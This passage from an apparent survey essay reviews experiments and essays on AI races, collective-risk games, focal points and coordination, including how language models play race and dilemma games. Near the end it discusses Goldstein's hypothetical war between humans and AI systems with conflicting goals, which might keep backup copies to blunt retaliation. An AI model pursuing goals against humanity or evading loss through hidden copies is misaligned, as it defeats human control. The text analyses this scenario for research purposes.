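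Both failures with a known target happened because a single student bought far fewer chips than promised. Even here, where efforts add up, a group that aims for exactly the required amount depends on its least reliable member.

Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* gives a theoretical reason for the difference. He argues that if avoiding a known threshold is worth much more than it costs, the threat of disaster enforces the agreement, so the treaty doesn't have to. Countries still have to coordinate, because, as *Cooperation in the face of disaster* points out, threshold games have several equilibria, including one in which nobody contributes.

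With the payoffs above, a €1 chip is worth its price to the buyer only if the threshold is known to lie within a range narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested several ranges with the same payoffs and found that cooperation changed where self-interest would predict. No group avoided disaster when the range was 140 to 160 chips or wider. When it was 145 to 155, four groups in ten avoided disaster, and the average chance of avoiding it was 75%.

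Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested whether better information could help a group that starts out uncertain about its target. They had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six, and each player started with $40. If a group's contributions fell short of its target, everyone in the group lost 90% of their remaining money. The target was either $120 or a random amount from $0 to $240. After five rounds, some of the groups with a random target got an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

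| What the group knew | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| Target of $120 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | 61% |

The wider warning didn't help. The narrower one seemed to help, but the rise from 42% to 61% could be chance, because each condition had only ten groups. Groups with the narrower warning could have made themselves completely safe for $22 each, but only two of the ten did.

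People can also be unsure how likely each possible threshold is. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* reports that this uncertainty reduced contributions the most. Other experiments have found no significant difference between known and unknown odds, according to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*.

AI is the harder case because nobody knows how capable a system has to be before its developers lose control of it, how much safety work would prevent that, or how likely each possible answer is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, firms keep their AI exactly as advanced as is safe, but to do that they would need to know where the limit is. If the experiments are a guide, groups that agree AI could kill everyone may still promise more restraint than they deliver, because each can tell itself that its next step probably isn't the fatal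 one. Warning signs would help only if they showed quite precisely where the danger lies.

The evidence is limited because the participants were mostly students playing for small sums, nobody could win a race, and the members of each group started with equal resources. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which software forced three rich players to contribute nothing for three rounds and three poor players to contribute the maximum. Once the players could choose, the rich ones still gave much less than the poor ones. When players could also make pledges, the rich ones signalled that they would compensate, and groups avoided disaster much more often. However, that experiment had a known threshold, and pledges tend to be honest when the threshold is known. The later section on how people and AI models play these games covers experiments framed as AI races.

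Barrett and Dannenberg think negotiators should change the payoffs instead of relying on fear of the threshold. The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, so staying out became more expensive than taking part. An AI agreement could similarly deny advanced chips to groups that refuse to join, though this would have little effect on a group that makes its own.

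### Free-riding between value systems

Altruistic groups can also free-ride. Some members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, have debated whether its usual advice amounts to free-riding. The advice is to give where an extra dollar does the most good by the donor's own values, which tends to mean causes that other people neglect. A donor who gives nothing to climate change work because governments already spend heavily on it is relying on people with other values to pay for something they all want.

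The two charitable funds described earlier, which each cleaned their own town's streets and left global warming alone, had this problem, and it gets worse with more groups. Suppose several equally rich groups each think a dollar spent on their own cause does 1.5 times as much good as a dollar spent on a shared one, and see no value in the other groups' causes. If two groups put all their money into the shared cause, each gets a third more of what it values than if they had spent it separately. With three groups, each gets twice as much as it would separately. In general, pooling is better if the number of groups is larger than the factor by which each prefers its own cause.

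Preventing an AI catastrophe could be a shared cause of this kind. One movement might care most about job losses from AI, another about animal welfare, and a government about its lead over a rival. All of them depend on human survival, but each could leave the work of preventing a catastrophe to the others.

One objection from critics within effective altruism was that people often think their own priority is 10 or 100 times as important as a shared one, in which case a handful of groups would lose by pooling their money. A defender of the free-riding argument replied that if each extra dollar given to a cause does less good than the last, some compromise nearly always benefits everyone, but accepted that the benefit might be too small to justify the effort of arranging it. Groups that disagree this strongly may also spend money winning over each other's supporters, and an agreement to stop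 could be worth a lot to them.

Another critic thought the disagreements came from careless thinking about charity rather than different values. The distinction matters little in practice, because people who can't be persuaded will act as if their values differed.

People also disagreed about whether existential risk is a shared concern. If Americans value a life at $5 million, each should be willing to pay $5,000 to remove a 0.1% chance of dying, or over $1.6 trillion nationwide. By that estimate they have a lot to gain from a lower risk of extinction, but they might not choose to spend the money on it. Some effective altruists care about existential risk mainly for the sake of future generations, who can't contribute money or take part in a bargain. An agreement among people alive today would protect future generations only as far as those people care about them.

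The most practical objection was that cooperating makes sense only with someone who will notice and might return the favour. A donor who gives to a climate charity out of solidarity can't expect "the climate movement" to decide to help the donor's cause in return. Defenders of cooperation replied that the larger danger was that people trying to do good would copy each other's free-riding. If it became normal, causes that everyone values would lose support. The objection is weaker for the leading AI companies and governments, because there are few of them, they watch each other closely, and each can make its spending on safety depend on what the others spend.

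## What do people and AI models do when they play these games?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers race each other online to see whether more danger would make them more careful. Each player ran an imaginary company and chose in every round between Safe development, which moved the company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so nobody knew which round would be the last. The expected length was nine rounds.

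Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. In each round, players also earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. Losers kept their points, but a winner who had chosen Unsafe could lose everything. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of ending with nothing.

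Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. People would play more safely when the risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and a person's willingness to gamble, measured beforehand, would predict how often that person chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. In the main analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both levels of risk.

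The researchers added the 10% treatment later, and people in it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may not explain this, because South Africans made up 69% of the players in that treatment and only 23% of those in the 60% treatment. The difference in how often people chose Unsafe isn't statistically significant in analyses that account for nationality, other personal characteristics, and the influence paired players have on each other.

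### Copying a rival and falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't planned to test. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. In the fullest analysis, the coefficient on a rival's previous Unsafe move is 0.607 (p = 0.002). For a player who had just chosen Safe and was about level with the rival, this would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%.

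The evidence is weaker for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development. The coefficient on a player's lead is −0.296 per step (p = 0.048), so being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%, but only when both players chose Safe in the previous round. For a player who had just chosen Unsafe, the combined coefficients imply that being ahead made another Unsafe move slightly more likely. The effect of falling behind after two Safe choices is also no longer significant (−0.238, p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out the player's first move.

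Both findings look weaker in the type of analysis the researchers registered in advance, which allows some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout the race. The coefficient for copying falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057), and the one for a player's lead is −0.286 (p = 0.064). This analysis may hide some real copying, because the researchers matched players at random and a pair could have become reckless by copying each other early on. Copying therefore seems fairly likely to be real, but the effect of falling behind needs to be tested in a new experiment. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that these associations don't establish that one move caused the next.

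### Which game were they playing?

Suppose each player makes the same choice in every round of a nine-round race. Two Safe players each get 9 points from the rounds and 50 from splitting the prize, or 59 in total. Two Unsafe players each get 18 from the rounds and 50 from the prize, or 68 in total, but they might lose it all, so each expects 68(1 − p), where p is the maximum risk. Mutual safety is better for both only if p is above about 13%.

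Putting the three risks into Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas gives the four payoffs for the whole race.

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock | 64% |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma | 56% |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Trust dilemma | 56% |

The 10% treatment is not a social dilemma, because two players who always choose Unsafe do slightly better than two who always choose Safe. Choosing Unsafe in that treatment therefore doesn't show a failure to cooperate. The game is a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum risk is between about 13% and 51%, and the experiment had no treatment in that range.

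The other two treatments are trust dilemmas. By the formula given earlier, a player should choose Safe at 60% only if they think the rival is at least 68% likely to choose it too. At 90%, a 3% likelihood is enough. People should therefore have chosen Safe much more often at 90%, but they didn't.

One possible reason is that players could change their minds from round to round, which restores some of the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma. Against a rival who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds wins the whole prize at a ninth of the maximum risk. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, this is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. But people chose Unsafe in more than half of all rounds, far more often than this strategy requires.

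Fernández Domingos and Han also simulated a population of players who imitate whichever strategies earn the most. When these players respond strongly to payoffs, they nearly always choose Unsafe at moderate risks and switch to Safe at high ones. The simulation fits the human results best when its players respond only weakly to payoffs and often pick a strategy at random.

The experiment also leaves out the main reason to fear an AI race, which is that the winner's AI might kill everyone. In the experiment, a reckless winner lost only their own money, and a player could avoid all danger by letting the rival win. The collective-risk experiments described earlier did include a shared disaster, but they had no race.

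### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the two-player race, each against itself. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models.

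Pham and colleagues also report how often five of the models chose Unsafe across the whole race at each level of risk. The human figures in this table exclude the first round.

| Player | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
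| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |

The Gemini models took fewer risks as the danger grew, while the two GPT models, like people, responded little or inconsistently. Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at high risk. Since mutual Unsafe play yields a slightly higher payoff at 10%, this pattern is close to the best that two players can do together. GPT-5-nano's caution at 10% slightly lowered its payoff. The rate of Unsafe choices in this game is therefore a poor measure of how safe or sensible a model is.

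GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but it didn't play like a person. Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each player's next move from the state of the race. The rival's previous move carried 48% of the weight for people, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4-nano and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5. People also varied much more. When the researchers sorted the first five rounds into 11 common patterns, they found all 11 among the human players but only two in Claude Opus 5's games.

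When Pham and colleagues used a short instruction to describe the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, the AI models' Unsafe play rose by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to Unsafe play. A model's choices in this race may therefore reflect its instructions more than any lasting attitude to risk.

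It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension only in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17%. The larger Claude models may do much better.

For races with more than two companies, Pham and colleagues used only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and ran ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

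| Companies | GPT-5-nano, Unsafe | GPT-5.4-nano, Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 83.7% |
| 4 | 26.8% | 87.0% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 84.0% |

Neither model became steadily more reckless as the number of rival companies grew. GPT-5.4-nano was much more reckless here than in the two-player race, but the payoffs and instructions also changed, so the extra companies may not be the cause.

Being behind had no consistent effect either. With no description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading. With a risk-loving executive, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal occurs because Unsafe moves are faster, so a reckless player is more likely to be in the lead. The same problem makes it hard to measure how falling behind affects people.

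### High-stakes stories

Cobben and colleagues tested models on single decisions in realistic settings. They had GPT-5.1 write a scenario for each match between an AI risk and a game, then grade each scenario for realism and for whether its payoffs fitted the game. They kept 1,535 of the 1,816 scenarios. In one, a defence minister must either accept verifiable limits on autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment, while a rival state faces the same choice.

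Fifteen models played both sides of each scenario. Cobben and colleagues counted an outcome as a success when the two choices gave the highest total payoff, which happened in 61% of cases.

| Game | Scenarios | Average success | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 490 | 47% | 2% to 98% |
| Chicken | 379 | 77% | 36% to 92% |
| Trust dilemma | 317 | 57% | 20% to 85% |
| Coordination | 180 | 80% | 50% to 92% |
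| Battle of the Sexes | 141 | 47% | 23% to 68% |
| No Conflict | 28 | 100% | 96% to 100% |

In the coordination game, the players only have to pick the same option. In the Battle of the Sexes, they also want to match, but each prefers a different option, as with the two friends and their coffee shops. No Conflict tests whether models can cooperate when they have no reason not to.

Claude 4.5 Opus got the best joint result in 98% of the prisoner's dilemmas, and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. A self-interested player has a reason to cooperate with a cooperator in the trust dilemma but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Gemini 3 Flash behaved much as such a player would, getting the best joint result in 85% of the trust dilemmas and 18% of the prisoner's dilemmas. But Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 both did worse in the trust dilemma (70% and 31%) than in the prisoner's dilemma (98% and 59%). Perhaps cooperation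 looks cautious in many of the prisoner's dilemma stories but risky in the trust dilemma ones.

The wording of the games strongly affected the models' choices. When Cobben and colleagues added the numerical payoffs to the stories, success in the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. When they removed the stories and left only the payoffs, models defected in about 91% of prisoner's dilemmas. The models seem to cooperate largely because the stories describe consequences for other people, and they can stop cooperating when the same decision is presented as a strategic calculation.

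Cobben and colleagues also added institutions to the stories, such as messages between the players, binding contracts or a trusted mediator. Across six models, the success rate was 62% without institutions. A mediator who privately recommended an action to each side helped most, raising the rate by 31 percentage points, while contracts raised it by only 3. In Chicken, contracts and messages led to more collisions, because models often refused to yield once they read that the other side would. The share of games ending in a collision rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. The institutions were only text added to the prompt, and nobody enforced the contracts, so the test measured how models react to a description of a contract.

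The averages probably overstate slightly how well a mix of different systems would do, because each model played against itself. When different models played each other, success was 6 points lower on average, and the most cooperative models bore most of the loss.

### Role-playing the race

In the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising*, teams act as governments and technology companies trying to develop radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, and the rest were for groups such as university courses, think tanks and AI companies. At least 39 included some players who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

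The games usually involved two states and two companies, which could negotiate, spy, act in secret and use military force. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that cooperation was difficult and usually happened only when governments imposed it, for instance by nationalising companies. Companies often stressed safety to governments while neglecting it internally. States that expected to lose often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Negotiations that started near the end of the game usually failed, and players often broke the agreements they did reach. The best outcomes came from recognising the danger early, building trust over several years and agreeing on strict verification.

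These findings use words such as "usually" and "often" to describe how frequently cooperation emerged, so they don't provide a rate to compare with the experiments. They also rest on the memories of three facilitators, who helped design the game, decided during play whether actions succeeded, and then co-wrote the paper. The facilitators filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. They also built some of their conclusions into the rules. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and then observed that companies usually raced ahead.

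The role-plays are more useful for finding ways agreements could fail than for estimating how often they would. They can produce problems that a game with only two choices could not. For example, a secret research project can undermine a treaty that every team signed in good faith, because each team has to guess what the others are hiding.

### From players to governments and companies

The finding that human players copy their rivals is the one most likely to matter outside the laboratory, but copying depends on seeing what a rival does. In the online race, each player saw the rival's last move, progress and accumulated risk after every round. AI developers can hide a decision to skip safety tests for months, and may also wrongly suspect a rival of skipping them. If companies copy what they believe their rivals are doing, a false rumour that one company is skipping tests could lead others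 to skip them as easily as a true one, while restraint would spread only if others could see it.

Companies and governments also decide through boards, ministries and advisers, who have more time to think than someone playing for £2 and can be fired for losing. None of these studies can show whether this would make them more careful or more afraid of falling behind.

The model results apply more directly to the real world in one respect, because officials and executives can ask a language model for advice. Many of the scenarios in Cobben and colleagues' benchmark read like such a request. Two governments in the same prisoner's dilemma could get opposite recommendations by consulting different models, and a government could get a less cooperative answer by adding a table of payoffs to its question. The exact rates will soon be out of date, since developers replace their models every few months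 and had already withdrawn two of the fifteen before the researchers could retest them.

The online race and the model tests also provide little evidence about how enemies would behave, since players competed for money or points and had no reason to fear what a rival would do if it won. The role-plays came closer because they set the United States against China. After watching them, Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded that good outcomes often required an agreement that let both democratic and non-democratic governments keep their autonomy and their own values.

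## What makes an option a focal point, and does it survive a conflict of interest?

In one game, everyone silently names a number greater than 0, and they all win a prize if the numbers match. Players tend to name 1, even though the prize is the same for any number and someone just picking a number might prefer 7. A player who names a personal favourite will match only by luck, because the others don't know what it is. Each player needs to name the number that the others expect everyone to name, and 1 stands out because it is the first whole number.

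*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) tested this idea in games where players cared only about matching. It compared people who were just picking an answer with people trying to match a partner. Focal points worked well in these games, and in some tasks the people trying to match were more likely to choose options that stood out, as Schelling had predicted. In most tasks, however, the two groups gave similar answers, so some players may have been choosing whatever they thought would come to other people's minds first.

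Economists have two main explanations for how people find focal points. In level-k thinking, a player tries to match someone who reacts to the labels without any strategy. A more sophisticated player tries to match the player who reasons that way, and so on. In team reasoning, each player looks for the rule that would be best for everyone if everyone followed it. If two players are trying to name the same number, a level-k player who thinks 7 is the most popular would name 7, but a team reasoner would name 1. In 2010 Bardsley and colleagues had the same people pick a label, guess someone else's pick and try to match a partner. The results gave some support to both explanations, according to *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey of this research.

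### Which games a focal point can solve

A focal point changes what each player expects the other to do, but not the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, this can be enough for cooperation. In the illustrative dilemma with disaster risks of 25% and 45%, a group holds back if it is at least 78% sure that its rival will too. If an obvious limit raised each group's confidence from 50% to 90%, both would hold back.

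Mutual restraint is the best outcome for both sides in a trust dilemma, but they may not expect it. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* discusses an example from the economist Lawrence Summers. Investors who keep their money in a fund gain $1 each if it survives and lose $10 if it fails, while those who withdraw neither gain nor lose. If one withdrawal would ruin the fund, an investor should stay only if at least 91% sure that everyone else will. They would all be better off if everyone stayed, but Summers expected them to withdraw because someone would suspect that someone else would be cautious.

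Focal points can also help negotiators settle on one of many possible agreements, as Schelling argued.

But a focal point can't solve a prisoner's dilemma that the players face only once. In the illustrative version, a group that is certain its rival will hold back gets 0.8 by holding back too and 0.9 by racing, so it races however obvious the agreed limit is.

When groups interact repeatedly, restraint can become an equilibrium, but racing remains one too. A focal point can help the groups settle on restraint. It can also establish what counts as cheating, which the groups must agree on to punish it reliably.

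Enforcement can work in a similar way. Starting from the same payoffs, if an outside authority imposes a penalty of 0.15 on any group that races, racing alone is worth 0.75 and a mutual race 0.27. The game is then a trust dilemma, and each group will hold back if it is at least 64% sure that the other will. If the penalty is above 0.24, holding back is best whatever the rival does, and the groups don't need a focal point.

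### When each side prefers a different option

Schelling thought focal points could survive a conflict of interest, because people who need to agree can't be choosy about what helps them do so. *The Power of Focal Points is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested this in Chicago with the famous Sears Tower and the little-known AT&T Building across the street. Participants imagined that they and another player would each go to one building and receive money only if they chose the same one.

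When meeting at either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building paid both players $100, 90% of 60 participants chose the Sears Tower. At that rate, two randomly paired players would match 82% of the time. In another version, meeting at the Sears Tower paid player 1 $100 and player 2 $101, and meeting at the AT&T Building paid the reverse. Only about 60% of 99 participants then chose the Sears Tower, which gives a matching rate of about 52%, close to the 50% they would get by tossing coins.

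Those payments were imaginary, but Crawford and colleagues also ran a version for real money, in which anonymous pairs of classmates chose between X and Y. The first amount in each cell is player 1's payoff, and the last column is calculated from the shares of players who chose X.

| If both choose X | If both choose Y | Player 1s choosing X | Player 2s choosing X | Chance that a random pair matches |
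|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

In all three games with a conflict of interest, players did worse than if they had tossed coins. This was because most players chose the option their partner preferred when the payoffs differed by ten cents, but the option they preferred themselves when the difference was a dollar or more.

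Crawford and colleagues explain this with a level-k model in which each player expects their partner to lean towards whichever option pays the partner more. For example, suppose player 1 thinks there is a 53% chance that player 2 will choose X. If Y pays player 1 ten cents more than X, X is still the better choice, with an expected value of $2.65 against $2.40. If Y pays a dollar more, its expected value rises to $2.82, so player 1 chooses Y. Player 2 reasons the same way with the options reversed. They therefore fail to coordinate in both cases, because each chooses the option that pays the other more when the difference is small, and the option that pays themselves more when it is larger. If they had used team reasoning, they would have ignored the ten cents and chosen X.

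When players' interests are completely opposed, each has reason to avoid doing what the other expects. *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking* describes experiments by Rubinstein and Tversky in which one player hid a prize in one of four boxes marked A, B, A and A, and another player opened one box. The third box stood out least, and 37% of hiders chose it, but so did 46% of seekers. Seekers found the prize 32% of the time, although hiders could have limited them to 25% by choosing at random. A state hiding an AI project from inspectors would face the same problem, because a location that seems inconspicuous to the state may seem a likely hiding place to the inspectors.

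### Cues that still help in bargaining

*Focal points in tacit bargaining problems* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2013) found that some cues remain powerful even when players want different things. Two players who couldn't communicate each proposed which of a set of valuable objects they would take. Cues linked particular objects to particular players without changing what the objects were worth. These cues led to more efficient outcomes, even when every efficient division was unequal. They also gave some players systematically more than others, so the disadvantaged players often accepted the division that the cues suggested.

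Perhaps these cues worked better than the label X because they suggested who should get what. The label makes one option stand out, but it gives the player who would earn less from that option no particular reason to accept it.

It also matters whether players prefer different outcomes or merely receive different amounts. If both possible agreements pay the same player $10 and the other $5, neither player has a reason to prefer one agreement. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) used an experiment to separate these two effects, and found that unequal payoffs didn't stop people from using focal labels and that conflict of interest was the main barrier to coordination. A group that is behind in AI might therefore accept a limit that leaves it behind, as long as no alternative limit would suit it better.

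Hiding the other side's payoffs doesn't solve the problem. In *Focal points and payoff information in tacit bargaining* (Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues, 2019), players who knew only their own payoffs still let those payoffs influence their choices, even though this couldn't help them coordinate. The cues made little difference to their success.

Rivals over AI can usually talk, which may make labels less important. In *Efficiency, Equality, and Labeling*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2014) let players negotiate over objects until a deadline. The players strongly tended to agree on efficient divisions that were as equal as possible. Equality could be a focal point for AI rivals too, but they would have to agree on what to equalise. Equal limits on computing power, equal sacrifices and equal shares of the benefits could lead to very different agreements.

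### Do language models find the same focal points?

Companies and governments increasingly use language models as agents, and those agents may have to coordinate without communicating. Even agents that want the same thing can fail if they have many equally good options and different underlying models or instructions lead them to choose differently. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) compares more than 20 models with people on standard coordination games and realistic tasks such as search and rescue.

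*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tests models on a focal-point game and two versions of the Battle of the Sexes, in which a match gives one player 10 and the other 7. The versions swap which option favours which player, so the researchers can tell whether a model is responding to the payoffs or just tends to pick the option called A. Two trust dilemmas test how models respond to risk. By the formula given earlier, a player needs to be at least 67% sure that the other player will cooperate in the first dilemma, and at least 75% sure in the second.

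One paper's title indicates that models from different companies and generations play competitive games similarly but differ in how they cooperate. A focal point that works between two copies of the same model may therefore fail between agents from rival companies.

Conflicts of interest seem to hinder models too. The models Cobben and colleagues tested succeeded far less often in the Battle of the Sexes than in the coordination game. However, the stories also differed between the games, so the conflict of interest may not explain the whole gap.

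### Plain rules and adjustable numbers

The online essay *Schelling points in the AGI policy space* argues that "Shut it all down", MIRI's call for governments to halt research on smarter-than-human AI, is a focal policy because people can remember it and compare it to bans on ozone-destroying chemicals. People distort ideas as they pass them on, and companies lobby for exceptions, but a simple rule lets everyone recognise and correct the distortions.

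The essay contrasts this with a ban on training runs that use more than a certain amount of computing power. That amount is what the essay calls a free variable, a number that each group can try to adjust in its own favour. A rule to stop if AI systems show unprompted deception has the same weakness, because people can argue about what counts as evidence.

Limits that have held in wars give this argument some support. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, draws on Schelling's study of how enemies avoid total war. The United States and China fought in Korea without attacking each other's territory, and countries strongly expect others not to use nuclear weapons. Schelling thought limits like these work because people recognise them without having to invent them. An island makes a good boundary because everyone can see where the water starts, whereas on land it is hard to say which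 small advance goes too far.

But numbers can also be focal. Schelling's list of conspicuous boundaries includes parallels of latitude, and some treaties with numerical limits have held for years. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited British, American and Japanese battleship tonnage in the ratio 5:5:3, and stayed in force until the end of 1936. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, and both countries met that limit by the 2018 deadline. Nobody would have guessed 1,550, but once it was in the treaty, each side knew what the other expected.

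The essay's argument is therefore strongest for campaigns that need public support and for rivals who can't negotiate. For governments that can sign a treaty, choosing the threshold is a bargaining problem, and it could be a hard one. The leading company would want a threshold just above its next model, while its competitors would want one low enough to block that model. The same kind of conflict made coordination fail in the X and Y game. Governments have already used different numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, while a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Both are powers of ten, which people find natural stopping places, but the US threshold was ten times higher.

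A full stop is also hard to define. Someone has to decide which systems and which research a ban on research involving smarter-than-human AI would cover. It is much easier to tell that a country has used a nuclear weapon than that a laboratory has broken such a ban, so a treaty based on a simple slogan could still lead to disputes.

*Schelling points in the AGI policy space* also identifies three other focal policies:

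- **Accelerate:** people with different goals, such as profit or freedom from government control, all oppose centralised control of AI development.
- **Beat China:** this policy can be self-fulfilling, because American efforts to win give China more reason to race.
- **Only One Org:** governments allow one organisation to do AGI research and ban it everywhere else. This could also reinforce itself, as each country that joins adds to the pressure on the rest.

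The essay favours Only One Org over a full stop if the world isn't on track to solve alignment, the problem of getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend. A single organisation would let people keep more of what they value, and shutting it down later would require convincing only a few decision-makers. But the organisation might continue despite warning signs, as Nate Soares of MIRI expects. The essay also suggests enforcing the monopoly with a limit on computing power, which is again an adjustable number.

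One commenter objected that calling these policies focal explains little, because an idea usually spreads first, when it is easy to communicate and appeals to a particular group, and people coordinate around it afterwards. This seems right about political movements. Being memorable also isn't enough. Each of the four focal policies has supporters who consider it obvious, so groups with different values can each rally around a different policy and fail to agree on a single one.

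### When rivals have nothing comparable to lose

Focal limits may be hardest to find when rivals are very different. Goldstein considers a possible war between humans and AI systems that have conflicting goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. He models the choice between limited and total war as a trust dilemma. If both sides limit the war, each gets 0.4, and if both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore limit the war if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

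Human enemies can form that expectation partly because they have similar things to lose. Each side has civilians and cities, so each knows that if it attacks the other's, the other can respond in kind. Goldstein argues that AI systems may lack these points of similarity:

- **Civilians:** any general-purpose AI might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians whom humans could offer to spare in return for their own safety.
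- **Territory:** AI systems may have no land of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities.
- **Weapons:** AI systems would be immune to biological weapons, and nuclear weapons might not threaten them any more than other weapons do.
- **Precedent:** the two sides would have no history of keeping limits with each other.

Reciprocity would be difficult for the same reason. Responding in kind works only if both sides can tell which response would be equivalent.

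Goldstein suggests creating the missing similarities by separating civilian AI systems from military ones, or by giving AI systems a physical territory, perhaps in Antarctica. He also adapts an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed publishing "price lists" for military actions. A list could match each human city with a cluster of computers, so that both sides knew which cluster the AI systems would lose if humans lost a given city.

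These arrangements might make threats clearer, but might not make both sides care about the limits. AI systems could have backup copies elsewhere, which would make losing a cluster of computers much less serious than losing a city. Language models learn from human writing, so future AI systems might recognise a river or a round number as an obvious boundary, but that wouldn't give them a reason to respect it.

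Human groups have much more in common, but their positions can still be lopsided. If a company and a movement that opposes it agree to stop training advanced AI, only the company has any training to stop. If the company broke the agreement, the movement couldn't respond by restarting its own training, as another company with a similar project could. It would need some other response, such as a lawsuit, a boycott or a campaign for new laws.

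## Could rival groups settle on everyone's values as the common goal?

A limit on computing power specifies how far rivals should hold back, but not what a powerful AI should do once somebody can build one safely. If each group expects the winner to impose its own values, each still has a reason to want to win. One proposed remedy is for all groups to commit in advance to the same goal, based on the values of all humanity.

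*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a goal of this kind, known as CEV. The AI would do what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were and had grown up farther together. In the paper's simplest example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request but not help him, because he would have asked for box B if he had known where the diamond was. CEV extends this reasoning to everyone at once, and to moral questions as well as factual ones.

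The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky's later Arbital page, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example that nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips, but people might never agree about pizza toppings. The AI should prevent the first and not intervene in the second. Yudkowsky thought that a strong, settled preference held by 10% of humanity might block a weak, confused preference held by a 60% majority, and that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about.

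Yudkowsky also wanted the AI's first instructions to be replaceable. If humanity's extrapolated wishes favoured a different system, or none, the AI would rewrite itself or shut down. CEV would require builders who can already make an AI reliably pursue a complicated goal. On Arbital, he calls CEV far too difficult for a first attempt and recommends starting with an AI that performs a limited task.

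### Taking away the motive to fight

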